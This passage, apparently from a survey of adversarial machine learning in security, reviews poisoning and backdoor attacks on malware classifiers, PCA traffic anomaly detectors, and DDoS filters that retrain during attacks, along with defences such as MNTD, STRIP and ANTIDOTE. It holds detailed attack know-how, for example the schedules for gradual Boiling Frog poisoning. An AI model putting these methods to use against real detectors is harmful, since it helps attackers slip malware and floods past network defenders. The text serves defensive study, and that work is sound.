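The strongest defence that Yang and colleagues tested was MNTD. The defender trains thousands of practice models, half of them with random backdoors, and trains another classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones by how they respond to certain inputs. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the chance that the defence rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

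MNTD scored 0.919 against the stealthiest attack by Severi and colleagues, which used copied combinations. It could therefore detect a backdoor in the model that no method of cleaning the data could remove. It scored 0.960 against an ordinary backdoor on the Android data, but against Jigsaw Puzzle its average stayed below 0.57 for every family tested.

The comparison with the Windows attack is uneven, because Yang and colleagues poisoned 4 per cent of the training data in that test but only 0.1 to 0.2 per cent in the tests of Jigsaw Puzzle. The higher rate may have made the Windows backdoor easier to find. MNTD also takes a lot of computation, requiring 4,608 practice models in these tests.

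A second defence, STRIP, examines individual files. It mixes a suspect file with many clean ones and checks whether the classifier's verdict stays suspiciously constant, as it should if a trigger outweighs the other features. STRIP reached an AUC of 0.801 against the ordinary Android backdoor but less than 0.5 against Jigsaw Puzzle. Two other defences, developed for image classifiers, also failed to detect Jigsaw Puzzle.

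Jigsaw Puzzle also worked better than the Windows attack when its triggers had to be built into working files. Yang and colleagues built the triggers from pieces of code taken from harmless apps. They could produce only 2,171 of the model's 10,000 features this way, and each piece of code tended to change other features as well. Even so, 79 to 93 per cent of the samples from the three families they tested evaded the classifier. MNTD's score stayed close to 0.5 even when the defender knew exactly which features the attacker could produce.

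The attack is more sensitive to how much of the training data the attacker has. With only 10 per cent of the training set, it succeeded 95 per cent of the time for one malware family but 49 per cent for another. Even when the defender had already trained on older samples from the same family, at least 88 per cent of the new ones still passed the classifier.

Yang and colleagues suggest that a defender could search for a separate backdoor in each malware family, though an attacker could respond by dividing a family into smaller ones. They also suggest dropping features peculiar to single families, so that a trigger has fewer features to combine with. They didn't test either idea, and the second could make unusual malware harder to recognise.

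### What still holds on newer data

EMBER's original files and the Android apps, which date from 2015 and 2016, are old for malware research. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) repeated the Windows attack on two later versions of EMBER, from 2018 and 2024, with 1 per cent poison and a LightGBM model. They compared poisoning randomly chosen harmless files with poisoning harmless ones that resemble malware, an approach that Wang, Feng and colleagues developed in *Not All Benignware Are Alike* (2025). Harmless files that resemble malware lie close to the boundary between the two classes, so the model depends more on the trigger to classify them.

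The table gives the share of previously detected malware that evaded detection once the trigger was added, averaged over three runs. The last column shows how much of the poison Isolation Forest found in the 2024 data when the attacker used malware-like files.

| Trigger | 2018, random files | 2018, malware-like files | 2024, random files | 2024, malware-like files | Poison found, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
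| Rare values | 78% | 98% | 16% | 99% | 100% |
| Weakly associated values | 70% | 99% | 15% | 99% | 100% |
| Copied combination | 47% | 87% | 7% | 72% | 3% |
| Weakly associated values that often occur together | 29% | 79% | 11% | 99% | 10% |

Severi and colleagues' original attack, which uses randomly chosen files, therefore works poorly on the 2024 data. It becomes effective again when the attacker chooses files that resemble malware. Triggers with rare values are still powerful and easy to remove, as they were in 2020.

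The result for copied combinations is worse for defenders. In the 2020 defence tests, the triggers that escaped cleaning protected little malware. In 2026, copied combinations got most of the malware through, although the result on the 2024 data varied a lot between runs. The new trigger in the last row was even more effective on that data, and 90 per cent of its poison escaped Isolation Forest. The other two cleaning methods also found much less of the poison when the trigger consisted of values that often occur together.

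However, Utomo and colleagues edited only lists of features and didn't build working programs. They used 17 features for the 2018 data and 19 for the 2024 data, chosen because it should be possible to change them in real files. They also assumed that the poisoned programs would be labelled harmless. An antivirus engine might be more likely to wrongly flag programs that resemble malware, and these would then enter the training set labelled as malware. The paper reports how much poison the defences found but not how many harmless files they removed.

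*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes poisoning that exploits cases where antivirus software and a learned detector disagree about a file, and *RAMP* (2026) proposes a way to strengthen clean-label backdoors. *PBP* (2024) is a defence that tries to repair a poisoned model without finding the poisoned files. It assumes that the defender can't get the full training set, and briefly retrains the model on a smaller set to neutralise the neurons that respond to the trigger. This could help a company that has bought a model from someone else. However, PBP is designed for neural networks, so it doesn't suit LightGBM, which has no neurons.

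### Evidence from deployed products

Severi, Shapira, Yang, Utomo and their colleagues trained their own models on research datasets, and none of their four papers documents a backdoor of this kind in a deployed product. By contrast, Severi and colleagues note that researchers had already demonstrated evasion against commercial malware classifiers. A company with a backdoored classifier might mistake the attack for ordinary missed malware, because the classifier's test results would look normal.

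Commercial training sets are much larger than EMBER. Severi and colleagues write that companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files for satisfactory detection. These experiments didn't test whether the attacks need the same share of poisoned files at that size. If they do, a training set of 100 million files would have to contain 100,000 poisoned files for an attack like Jigsaw Puzzle, a million for the Windows attack of 2020 and 7.5 million for the one by Shapira and colleagues.

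Shapira and colleagues suggested that an attacker could reach such numbers by hiding the trigger in a widely used code library, so that other developers' programs would carry it into the shared collections. The attacker would have little control over which programs carried the trigger. They found that randomly chosen files could still work, but less effectively. In Utomo and colleagues' tests on the 2024 data, poisoning with random files at a rate of 1 per cent got at most 17 per cent of the malware through.

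## Slow poisoning of traffic detectors that learn what is normal

Many traffic detectors treat recent traffic as normal and raise an alarm when later traffic looks different. They use no labels, so poisoning them does not require someone to label the attacker's data harmless, as poisoning a malware classifier does. An attacker who plans to flood a victim next month can send extra traffic along the same route now, so that the detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal. In the Berkeley taxonomy, this is a causative, targeted integrity attack.

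### How PCA finds unusual traffic

Traffic on the links of a large network tends to rise and fall together, for example between night and day. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard statistical method for finding such patterns. It subtracts the average traffic from each measurement, then finds the direction in which the measurements vary most. A direction is a fixed mix of links, such as two extra units of traffic on link A for every extra unit on link B. PCA then finds the direction that captures the most remaining variation, and so on.

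The detector keeps the first few directions as its model of normal traffic. It splits each new measurement into a part that lies along these directions and a remainder, and raises an alarm if

‖(I − VVᵀ)(x − c)‖² > Q

Here x is the list of traffic volumes on all links, c is their average, and the columns of V are the learned directions. Multiplying by I − VVᵀ removes the part along those directions, so the left side is the squared length of the remainder. The detector sets the threshold Q from the remainders in its training data.

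Suppose a network has two links whose traffic varies independently, with a variance of 100 on the first and 4 on the second. A detector that keeps one direction will keep the first link, because its traffic varies more. If a flood adds 20 units to the second link, all 20 are in the remainder. The squared remainder is then about 400, compared with about 4 for normal traffic, so the flood stands out.

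Now suppose an attacker adds fluctuating traffic to the second link during training, raising that link's variance to 124. The second link becomes the learned direction. The remainder then consists only of traffic on the first link, so the same flood adds nothing to it and the detector misses the flood completely.

The attacker needs less traffic for this than the jump from 4 to 124 suggests, because variance depends on the squares of the fluctuations. Adding 21.9 units to half of the measurements is enough, and raises the second link's average by 11 units. Adding 36.5 units to a tenth of them has the same effect on the variance but raises the average by only 3.7 units. The direction switches all at once in this example, but it usually turns gradually on a real network, where traffic on different links is correlated.

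### The Abilene experiments

In *Antidote* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues tested such attacks on a PCA detector that Lakhina, Crovella and Diot had proposed in 2004. Nelson's doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), gives the fullest account. The data came from Abilene, a US backbone network with 12 nodes and therefore 144 flows, one for each pair of entry and exit nodes. Every five minutes, the detector receives the total traffic on each of 54 links, but not the individual flows. Most of the variation in these totals lies along four directions.

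The imagined attacker wants to send a denial-of-service attack through the network along one flow without triggering an alarm. The attacker controls some machines or a router at the entry node, and can add traffic but can't delay or remove anyone else's. Nelson compared three attackers:

- One knows nothing about current traffic and adds a fixed amount at random times.
- One sees the traffic on the entry link and adds more when that link is already busy, which makes the peaks higher.
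- One knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add traffic anywhere. Nobody could do this in practice, but it shows roughly how far such attacks can go.

The researchers trained the detector on one week of August 2004 and tested it on the next. They simulated a flood on each flow in each five-minute interval, 290,304 floods in all. Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67 per cent of them. It was already weak on two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles, which lay close to the directions it had learned, but that would have helped an attacker only if they happened to be targeting one of those flows.

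When the added traffic raised the average load on the affected links by 10 per cent, the detector missed 28 per cent of floods by the attacker who saw one link and 38 per cent by the attacker who saw everything. At 30 per cent extra traffic, it missed about nine in ten floods by the attacker who saw everything, though Nelson thought an increase of that size would probably reveal the poisoning. Adding traffic at random had the least effect.

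Once the second attacker had raised the load by 20 per cent, the detector was on average little better than guessing at any threshold. The calculation for the all-seeing attacker showed that the best plan was to add traffic only along the flow that the attacker intended to flood. This surprised the researchers a little, because one might expect an attacker to do better by poisoning a big flow that dominates the learned directions, and then attacking along a smaller one that shares some of its links.

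Nelson chose the two weeks because PCA missed the fewest floods then, so they favoured the detector. Its measured false alarm rate may also be too low. Nobody knew which events in the recorded traffic were real attacks, so the researchers counted false alarms only when traffic was close to a smooth forecast. This excluded the unusual but legitimate peaks most likely to cause false alarms.

Each flood followed a single flow. A distributed attack enters through many nodes at once, so an attacker would presumably have to poison several flows to hide it. Nelson expected distributed poisoning to be more powerful but left it for later work.

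### Spreading the attack over several weeks

In these experiments, the operator retrains the detector each week on the previous week's traffic, excluding anything that triggered an alarm. The attacker therefore starts with small additions to the traffic, and each week's poisoned model allows slightly larger ones into the next week's training data.

Nelson calls this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) uses the same image for an attack on network coordinate systems, which predict the delay between computers without measuring every pair.

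The table shows how many floods the PCA detector missed under three schedules. The third column gives the total growth in average traffic on the attacked links, compounded from the weekly rate.

| Weekly growth | Weeks of poisoning | Extra traffic by then | Floods missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 22% | over 50% |
| 5% | 3 | 16% | 50% |
| 15% | 3 | 52% | over 70% |

To get half the floods through, the attack in a single week needed about 18 per cent more traffic. The gradual attack in the middle row does this by adding 5 per cent a week, so by the third week the links carry about 16 per cent more than at the start. This saves the attacker little traffic, but no single week shows a large jump. Nelson writes that the gradual attack needs only 5 per cent more traffic, but that figure is the growth per week, not the total.

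Discarding suspicious traffic did little to stop the slower schedules. At growth rates of up to 5 per cent, the detector threw out only about 5 per cent of the added traffic. At 15 per cent it rejected much more at first, but after a month the poisoned model rejected as little as under the other schedules.

These tests used simulated traffic with a stable weekly pattern. The real Abilene traffic changed so much that the PCA detector often worked badly from one week to the next even without an attack. Nelson argues that stable traffic is the best case for PCA, so an attack that works on it should also work on real traffic. That is plausible for the detector, but a human operator might well notice steady growth on one route of an otherwise stable network. On a real network, growth of 2 per cent a week could pass for rising demand for some time, although it would nearly triple the traffic in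 a year.

The poor results on clean traffic also make it unclear how many operators could rely on such a detector even without an attack. In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues tested PCA on a week of traffic from the Abilene and Geant backbones and found it difficult to tune for practical use. According to Nelson, they also showed that routing outages can distort the learned directions much as an attacker would.

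### ANTIDOTE

The defence that Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues built, ANTIDOTE, still learns a few directions and raises an alarm when the remainder is large. It differs in how it measures variation. Variance squares every deviation, so a few large bursts can dominate it. ANTIDOTE uses the median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD = median of |x − median of all x|

The MAD multiplied by 1.4826 equals the standard deviation if the data follow a bell curve. Bursts of any size change the MAD little as long as they affect a small share of the measurements. An attacker has to control about half of the measurements to push it arbitrarily high.

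In the two-link example, the first link has a standard deviation of 10. The table gives both measures of variation for the second link, assuming its normal traffic follows a bell curve.

| Traffic on the second link | Standard deviation | 1.4826 × MAD |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 | 2 |
| 36.5 extra units in a tenth of measurements | 11.1 | 2.3 |
| 21.9 extra units in half of measurements | 11.1 | 16.2 |

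Rare bursts of traffic distort ordinary PCA but barely affect the MAD, which stays far below the first link's value of 10. Adding traffic in half of the measurements distorts both, and the MAD even overstates the amount added.

No simple formula gives the direction with the largest MAD, so ANTIDOTE searches for it with PCA-Grid, an algorithm that Croux and colleagues published in 2007. PCA-Grid starts with one direction and tries a series of angles between it and each link in turn. It keeps the best direction so far and repeats the search over a narrower range of angles. ANTIDOTE also replaces the average c with the spatial median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the measurements.

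The threshold needed changing too. The original one assumes that the remainders follow a bell curve, but Nelson found that large remainders were more common than that. With the directions from PCA-Grid, the old threshold was much too low and would have flagged a lot of normal traffic. ANTIDOTE instead assumes a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values, and sets

Q = m + b·ln(1/(2β))

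where m is the median of the squared remainders in the training data, b is proportional to their MAD, and β is the share of normal measurements that may trigger an alarm. For one false alarm in a thousand, the logarithm is 6.2. Since m and b both come from medians, a few poisoned measurements can't move the threshold far.

ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as ordinary PCA at every level of poisoning by the attacker who saw one link. With 10 per cent extra traffic, it would miss roughly 14 per cent of floods instead of 28. It did better on most of the 144 flows, and both detectors worked very well on the flows where PCA was ahead.

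The all-seeing attacker had the least success against ANTIDOTE, but the researchers had optimised that attack against ordinary PCA, so the result reflects the test more than the defence. Adding traffic at random times worked about as well against ANTIDOTE as against PCA, though the effect was small in both cases. Nelson attributes this to the additions shifting roughly half of the measurements by the same amount (see the last row of the table). He didn't test an attack designed for ANTIDOTE and lists the worst such attack as an open question, but he thought it unlikely that any attack could disable the detector completely.

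ANTIDOTE also resisted gradual poisoning better. After ten weeks at 1 or 2 per cent growth, it missed fewer than 20 per cent of floods. At 5 and 15 per cent, the attack succeeded more often for a few weeks and then less often, because ANTIDOTE classified more and more of the added traffic as abnormal and kept it out of the training data. Slow growth therefore works best for the attacker, but it takes months to give a modest chance of evading detection.

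On clean traffic, ANTIDOTE was slightly less accurate than ordinary PCA, as measured by AUC, which the Jigsaw Puzzle tests also used. Nelson shows the difference in a chart without giving a figure and calls it insignificant. With 5 per cent extra traffic, ANTIDOTE already had the higher AUC. Whether an operator would also consider the difference insignificant depends on the threshold in use. With 2,016 measurements a week, each extra tenth of a percentage point of false alarms means about two more alarms a week.

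### How far an attacker can move an average

The PCA detector in these experiments learns only from the past week's traffic. A longer training window should make it harder to poison but slower to adapt. This trade-off is easier to calculate for the simple detector that Barreno and colleagues analysed in 2006. Its centre is a running average of the measurements it has accepted, and it accepts anything within a fixed distance r of that centre. Nelson uses a detector of this type to illustrate gradual poisoning.

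The attacker's best move is to send measurements that lie just inside the boundary, always in the same direction. Each one pulls the centre a little further that way, and the boundary moves with it. Suppose the detector has learned from n normal measurements and then sees m from the attacker. If it keeps everything, the k-th attack measurement moves the centre by r/(n + k), because it is one of n + k measurements in the average. The total shift is at most

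r·ln(1 + m/n)

Because of the logarithm, the number of attack measurements needed grows exponentially with the distance the centre must move. A flood at a distance of 4r from the original centre passes once the centre has moved by 3r. With n = 1,000, that takes about 19,100 attack measurements.

If the detector forgets, the attack is much cheaper. One common method gives each new measurement a fixed weight of 1/n and shrinks the weight of all older ones to make room. Each attack measurement then moves the centre by r/n, however many came before, and the total shift is

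r·m/n

The same flood now needs 3,000 attack measurements. The average is even easier to shift if the detector uses only the latest 1,000 measurements and drops the oldest each time it adds a new one. The attacker's first measurements replace normal ones, and later measurements replace the attacker's own early ones, which are further from the attacker's target.

The last column of the table shows how forgetting helps the detector adapt to changes in legitimate traffic. It gives the number of measurements the detector needs to move its centre nine-tenths of the way to the new level after legitimate traffic shifts permanently by a small amount, well inside the boundary.

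| What the detector remembers | Attack measurements to move the centre by 3r | Normal measurements to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, starting with 1,000 | about 19,100 | 9,000 |
| Recent measurements more, with weight 1/1,000 for each new one | 3,000 | about 2,300 |
| Only the latest 1,000 | about 1,700 | 900 |

The detector that keeps all its past measurements also adapts more slowly as it ages. With a year of measurements in its average, it would take nine more years to adapt to the change.

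These figures assume that the attacker's measurements are the only ones arriving, which flatters the attacker. Normal traffic pulls the centre back. Suppose the attacker supplies a share ν of the measurements and the detector keeps learning from all the normal ones. At a shift of d, an attack measurement pulls the centre forward in proportion to r, and a normal one pulls it back in proportion to d. The forces balance when ν·r = (1 − ν)·d, so on average the centre can't move beyond

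d = r·ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5 per cent of the measurements can shift the centre by at most about a twentieth of r, however long the attack lasts. A shift of 3r would require control of 75 per cent. The limit is the same for all three kinds of memory, so forgetting affects only how fast the attacker reaches it.

The limit holds only while the detector accepts normal traffic. Once the centre has moved so far that some normal measurements fall outside the boundary, the detector stops learning from them, and normal traffic pulls the centre back less strongly. Those measurements also trigger false alarms, and an operator who investigates the alarms may discover the poisoning. But if the operator assumes that the traffic has changed and lowers the detector's sensitivity, this helps the attacker.

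A small share of traffic did much more damage on Abilene because PCA learns from variance, so larger bursts have more influence unless the operator filters the training data. The running-average detector rejects any measurement further than r from its current average, which limits how far each one can shift that average.

### Detectors that learn continuously

Newer detectors often update much more frequently than once a week. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied how well continuously trained autoencoders, a type of neural network, withstand poisoning when used to detect attacks on industrial control systems. In those systems, physics and the plant's design limit which readings are plausible. Internet traffic has no such limits, so the results don't carry over directly to flood detection.

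*METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for long-running break-ins that learns incrementally from records of what programs do on a computer. The paper lists learning malicious behaviour as one of four problems that such a system has to solve, and the detector tracks suspicious states to avoid absorbing them into its model of normal activity. Its main purpose is to reduce false positives when legitimate behaviour changes. An intruder who isn't trying to influence the model's updates is easier to defend against than one who chooses each action for its effect on the next model, as the attacker on Abilene did.

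## Poisoning DDoS filters that retrain during an attack

The gradual attacks on the Abilene detector took weeks because the operator retrained it once a week. Some DDoS filters retrain every minute during an attack, so an attacker can influence the next model almost at once. The flood becomes the training data, so the attacker needs no extra traffic to poison the filter.

### Why these filters learn during an attack

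A large flood is easy to notice because traffic suddenly multiplies, but deciding which requests to drop is harder because the attack may not resemble any earlier one. An online filter therefore builds one model from normal traffic before the attack and another from the unlabelled mix of legitimate and malicious requests that arrives during it.

N-over-D, a filter of this kind, gives each request x the score

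score(x) = N(x) / D(x)

where N(x) is how common such requests are in normal traffic and D(x) is how common they are during the attack. If the attack makes up a share α of current traffic, the probability that x is legitimate is (1 − α) times this score. The filter estimates α from the volume of traffic and drops about that share of requests, starting with the lowest scores.

The filter learns D from the last interval, typically a minute, and applies it to the next one. This works if the attack stays the same.

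### A three-minute example

Suppose a website normally receives short, medium and long requests in equal numbers. During an attack, 100 legitimate requests of each length arrive every minute, along with 1,200 attack requests. The filter drops 80 per cent of these 1,500 requests, or 1,200 a minute.

In the first minute, all the attack requests are short. The filter has no data on the attack yet, so it drops requests at random. It then detects that short requests have risen from a third of the traffic to 87 per cent. They now score 0.38, while medium and long ones score 5. If the attacker kept sending short requests, the filter would drop 1,200 of the 1,300 short requests in the second minute. It would drop 31 per cent of the legitimate requests and let through 8 per cent of the attack.

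Instead, the attacker switches to long requests in the second minute and medium ones in the third.

| Minute | Attack requests | What the filter last learned to drop | Legitimate requests dropped | Attack requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short | Nothing yet | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | Long | Short | 86% | 21% |
| 3 | Medium | Long | 86% | 21% |

In the second minute, the filter drops all 100 short requests, which are now all legitimate. It then drops 1,100 of the medium and long requests at random, because both types still score 5. This is slightly worse than dropping 80 per cent of all requests at random.

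Training the filter on a longer period doesn't necessarily help. Over the three minutes combined, each length makes up a third of the traffic, as it does normally, so a filter trained on all three would give every request the same score.

### The MimicShift experiments

Tann and Chang (2021), in *Poisoning Online Learning Filters*, tested this kind of attack on two filters that Tann had helped to design, N-over-D and the Iterative Classifier. The Iterative Classifier trains a single model to accept normal traffic and reject an estimated share of the traffic that arrives during a DDoS attack. Both filters retrained every minute and were set to drop 80 per cent of requests.

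The attack traffic came from MimicShift, a system of three neural networks. One imitates how a chosen feature, such as request length, varies in recorded traffic. Another generates requests to match, and the third classifies requests as real or generated. The researchers prepared three mixes of request lengths and switched between them at random during the attack. They tested one scenario in which the attacker had a sample of the victim's normal traffic to imitate, and another in which the attacker had only traffic from an earlier attack.

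The tests drew on three recorded attacks. Two, named after the flooding tools HULK and LOIC, came from CICIDS2017, an artificial dataset with normal traffic modelled on 25 users. The third, CAIDA07, was a real attack that lasted about an hour in August 2007.

For comparison, Tann and Chang ran a filter that used only the model of normal traffic and learned nothing during the attack. The table shows the results for an attacker who has a sample of normal traffic.

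| Attack | Fixed filter: legitimate dropped | Fixed filter: attack let through | N-over-D: legitimate dropped | N-over-D: attack let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HULK | 28% | 4% | 63% | 15% |
| LOIC | 24% | 6% | 65% | 16% |
| CAIDA07 | under 1% | 2% | 80% | 20% |

Learning during the attack made N-over-D perform much worse than the filter that learned nothing, though both filters received the same traffic and dropped the same share of requests. This is the study's best evidence that the changing traffic corrupted the model.

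The table's figures for attack traffic let through are calculated from the published recall, which here means the share of attack requests that the filter drops. Tann and Chang also give false negative rates of 76 to 90 per cent for N-over-D, which would mean that most of the attack got through. The recall and these rates can't both be right, because they must add up to 100 per cent. For N-over-D, the recall agrees with the published accuracy and precision.

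The discrepancy affects the paper's main claim, that the attack can make the filters worse than a 50-50 guess. A filter that drops 80 per cent of requests at random drops 80 per cent of the legitimate ones and lets 20 per cent of the attack through. By that standard, N-over-D was no better than chance on CAIDA07 but clearly better on the other two datasets. As in the three-minute example, more data didn't help it. When it trained on the whole LOIC attack at once, it did fall below chance, dropping 97 per cent of legitimate requests and letting through 24 per cent of the attack.

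The paper also compares these results with earlier tests on the original, unchanging attacks, in which N-over-D dropped between 0.5 and 10 per cent of legitimate requests. This comparison exaggerates the effect of MimicShift, because the published figures imply that N-over-D dropped only half of all requests in the earlier tests. About 61 per cent of the requests in the original HULK traffic were malicious, so even a perfect filter would have dropped nearly half of the legitimate requests if it had dropped 80 per cent of all requests.

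The results for the Iterative Classifier are harder to interpret because the LOIC figures seem inconsistent. It reportedly dropped 57 per cent of legitimate requests on HULK, 20 per cent on LOIC and 11 per cent on CAIDA07, and its accuracy on LOIC was given as 21 per cent. But the N-over-D figures imply that it dropped 80 per cent of traffic that was 80 per cent malicious, which would make its accuracy at least 60 per cent. In one test on CAIDA07, where the attacker had no normal traffic to imitate, it dropped 99.8 per cent of legitimate requests.

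### Changing the training interval

Tann and Chang's countermeasure makes it harder for the attacker to time the changes. The filter collects traffic for five minutes before its first update, then waits a random interval of one to three minutes before each later one. The table shows the effect on the Iterative Classifier's results.

| Attack | Attacker's sample | Legitimate dropped | Attack let through, as published | Attack let through, from recall |
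|---|---|---|---|---|
| HULK | Normal traffic | 57% → 45% | 68% → 26% | 7% → 33% |
| LOIC | Normal traffic | 20% → 76% | 88% → 75% | 45% → 64% |
| CAIDA07 | Normal traffic | 11% → 3% | 94% → 10% | 2% → 7% |
| HULK | Earlier attack | 68% → 47% | 100% → 72% | 32% → 56% |
| LOIC | Earlier attack | 84% → 57% | 100% → 72% | 0% → 48% |
| CAIDA07 | Earlier attack | 99.8% → 99.96% | 3% → 99.8% | 2% → 81% |

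With the countermeasure, the filter dropped fewer legitimate requests in four of the six cases. The published false negative rates imply that it also let less of the attack through in five cases, but the recall figures imply that it let more through in all six. Accuracy fell in four cases. The best result was on CAIDA07 when the attacker imitated normal traffic, where accuracy rose from 88 to 94 per cent. These mixed results don't support the paper's claim that the countermeasure dramatically reduces the attack's success.

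It didn't help N-over-D either. On HULK and LOIC, N-over-D dropped more legitimate traffic than before, with increases ranging from slight to considerable. On CAIDA07, its accuracy, precision and recall stayed the same to four decimal places, although its reported false positive rate fell from 80 to 19 per cent. The new figure is exactly 100 per cent minus the precision, so it is probably the share of dropped requests that were legitimate, not the share of legitimate requests that were dropped.

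Waiting five minutes for the first update also leaves the filter without a model of the attack during that time. The HULK attack lasted only 17 minutes, so the wait would take up almost a third of it.

An attacker can't poison the fixed filter, because it isn't learning, but it performed badly against the original attacks. Against LOIC, it dropped 70 per cent of legitimate requests while dropping only half of all traffic. An attacker could therefore use an ordinary flood against such a filter instead of poisoning.

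### How realistic the attack is

The attacker Tann and Chang describe doesn't know the filter's features or algorithm. The attacker can send a few test requests to see whether the server refuses them, but must also guess roughly how often the filter retrains. This takes modest knowledge, and the attacker should be able to change the traffic of machines they already control.

The generated traffic is less convincing, because the fixed filter detected it more easily than the original floods even though it was designed to look normal. Tann and Chang concede that their aim of making the filters fail did not require realistic traffic. They also fed the generated requests to the filters as data rather than flooding a working server. An attacker would have to produce requests that a real server accepts, from machines with their own delays and network addresses.

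The normal traffic is another weakness of the experiments. Twenty-five modelled users poorly represent the visitors to a busy website, and the publishers of the CAIDA07 recording had removed as much legitimate traffic as they could. The experiments show that a changing attack can mistrain the two filters, but they don't establish how many real visitors a commercial filter would block.

### Labels from requests to drop traffic

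A filter can also learn from victims, who know when they are under attack. Wichtlhuber, Strehle and colleagues (2022) used this idea in *IXP Scrubber* at internet exchange points (IXPs), where many networks exchange traffic. Most of the researchers worked for DE-CIX, a company that runs such exchanges.

When a flood hits one of its addresses, a network can ask its neighbours to drop all traffic to that address, which is called blackholing. Some neighbours ignore the request, so the unwanted traffic still crosses the internet exchange, where IXP Scrubber records a sample and labels it as blackholed. IXP Scrubber can thus collect labelled examples of new attacks without anyone sorting traffic by hand. At the exchange DE-CIX, an average of 2,580 blackholes were active at a time in 2021.

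The labels are imperfect because a blackhole applies to all traffic sent to an address, including legitimate requests. More than 87.5 per cent of the blackholed traffic came from ports (numbers that identify a service) known for DDoS attacks, compared with about 7.5 per cent of other traffic, so up to 12.5 per cent of the blackholed traffic may have been harmless.

IXP Scrubber retrains daily rather than every minute. In tests at five exchanges, a model trained on only the first day soon became outdated, while one retrained every day on the past month stayed accurate. On an equal mix of blackholed and other traffic, the best model misjudged 1.2 per cent of each. The researchers also bought small attacks on their own systems from DDoS-for-hire services, and the model recognised these almost as well. This data is much more realistic than MimicShift's, but IXP Scrubber only made predictions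 and dropped no traffic.

### Who could falsify the signal

IXP Scrubber scores each value v of a feature, such as a port or a sender's address, by

score(v) = ln (share of blackholed traffic with v / share of other traffic with v)

This has the same form as Polygraph's token score, and an attacker can try to move it in either direction. The attacker could make attack traffic look harmless by sending similar traffic that nobody blackholes, or make legitimate traffic look malicious by sending imitations of it to an address and having that address blackholed.

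Wichtlhuber and colleagues discuss both attacks in an appendix that was not peer-reviewed, and consider them difficult to carry out. The attacker would have to rent connections at the exchange and send traffic to addresses in the attacker's own network. For the second attack, the attacker would also have to announce blackholes for those addresses. The exchange's operator could also set the scores of important services by hand, so that web traffic, for example, always counts as harmless.

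They also argue that to change the score of web traffic, an attacker would have to send as much of it as the exchange normally carries, which could be several terabits per second. This seems too high, at least for making web traffic look suspicious, because the formula compares web traffic's share of blackholed traffic with its share of normal traffic, and blackholed traffic is usually less than 0.1 per cent of the total. At an exchange carrying 10 terabits per second, that is at most 10 gigabits per second. If half of the normal traffic is web traffic, another 10 gigabits per second of blackholed web traffic would make the two shares equal and lower the score to neutral. This is a rough estimate, because the system samples traffic flows rather than bits. The attacker would still have to keep this up for much of the month that the model learns from, as a paying member that the exchange could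 identify.

An attacker needs much less traffic to poison the filter against a service that few people use, for the same reason that rare words were the easiest to poison in SpamBayes. Fixed scores protect web traffic, but the operator may not think to fix the score for a small online game's port.

An attacker may not need to join the exchange. If they flood a member's customer with traffic that resembles the game's, the member may blackhole the customer's address, which some networks' equipment does automatically. The traffic would then enter the training set correctly labelled as unwanted, much as scanning got a worm author's chosen traffic into Autograph's suspicious pool.

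The researchers thought the most likely poisoning attack was to forge sender addresses so that innocent machines looked like sources of floods. They answered that forged addresses are already common in DDoS traffic and that the model also uses ports, packet sizes and volumes. They didn't test any of these attacks.

Human review provides another check. IXP Scrubber turns frequent patterns in blackholed traffic into simple blocking rules, and operators accept or reject each one. In a small trial, two operators and three of the researchers reviewed 38 rules in under seven minutes on average. The rules they accepted blocked 77 per cent of the attack traffic and 0.4 per cent of the harmless traffic. The trial included no planted misleading rules, so it doesn't show whether reviewers would spot one.

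### Models shared between exchanges

Several networks can train a detector together, which gives each of them data on more attacks, but bad data from one can then affect them all. Wichtlhuber and colleagues combined data from five exchanges in Europe and the United States and found that the joint model worked slightly better than separate ones.

Complete models often performed badly when moved from one exchange to another, because the attack traffic at each exchange came from very different machines. When each exchange kept its own scores for addresses and ports and imported only the classifier that combines them, performance usually stayed above 98 per cent of a perfect score.

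This division should also limit some poisoning, because if an attacker gave an innocent machine a bad score at one exchange, the score would stay there. An attack that corrupted the classifier itself could still spread. One company ran all five exchanges, so the experiment didn't have to deal with a participant that might lie.

Competing networks would have to check each other's contributions, possibly without seeing the underlying traffic. Checking each contribution against a common test set could exclude honest participants, as RONI did in the federated-learning test, where each participant held different digits. The five exchanges had similarly uneven data.

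### Backdoors in related traffic classifiers

In *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), Severi, Boboila and colleagues used backdoor poisoning against models that analyse network traffic to recognise botnets (groups of hijacked computers) or identify the application behind a connection. They did not test DDoS detectors.

The attacker controls one or a few machines on the monitored network and can add connections but can't change labels or other machines' traffic. The classifier sees only summaries, such as the number of connections and the bytes sent by each machine in a given period. The attacker estimates which of these figures matter most and finds a real pattern of connections that produces unusual values for them. The controlled machines repeat this pattern, called the trigger, among their harmless traffic.

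The attack had a notable success rate against both a neural network and a model based on decision trees when only 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the training data was poisoned. The attacker could choose the features using a stand-in model, without querying the victim's. Isolation Forest failed to find the poisoned data. Severi and colleagues also used a statistical model to fill in the less important details of the trigger, which made it look more like normal traffic.

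A DDoS detector that learns from similar summaries might be vulnerable too. But the trigger works by changing totals and extreme values within a period, and a flood might swamp it by changing those same values drastically. A filter like N-over-D also has no "harmless" label for attack-time traffic, so the attacker would have to poison its model of normal traffic before the attack.

### Tests on old datasets and live traffic

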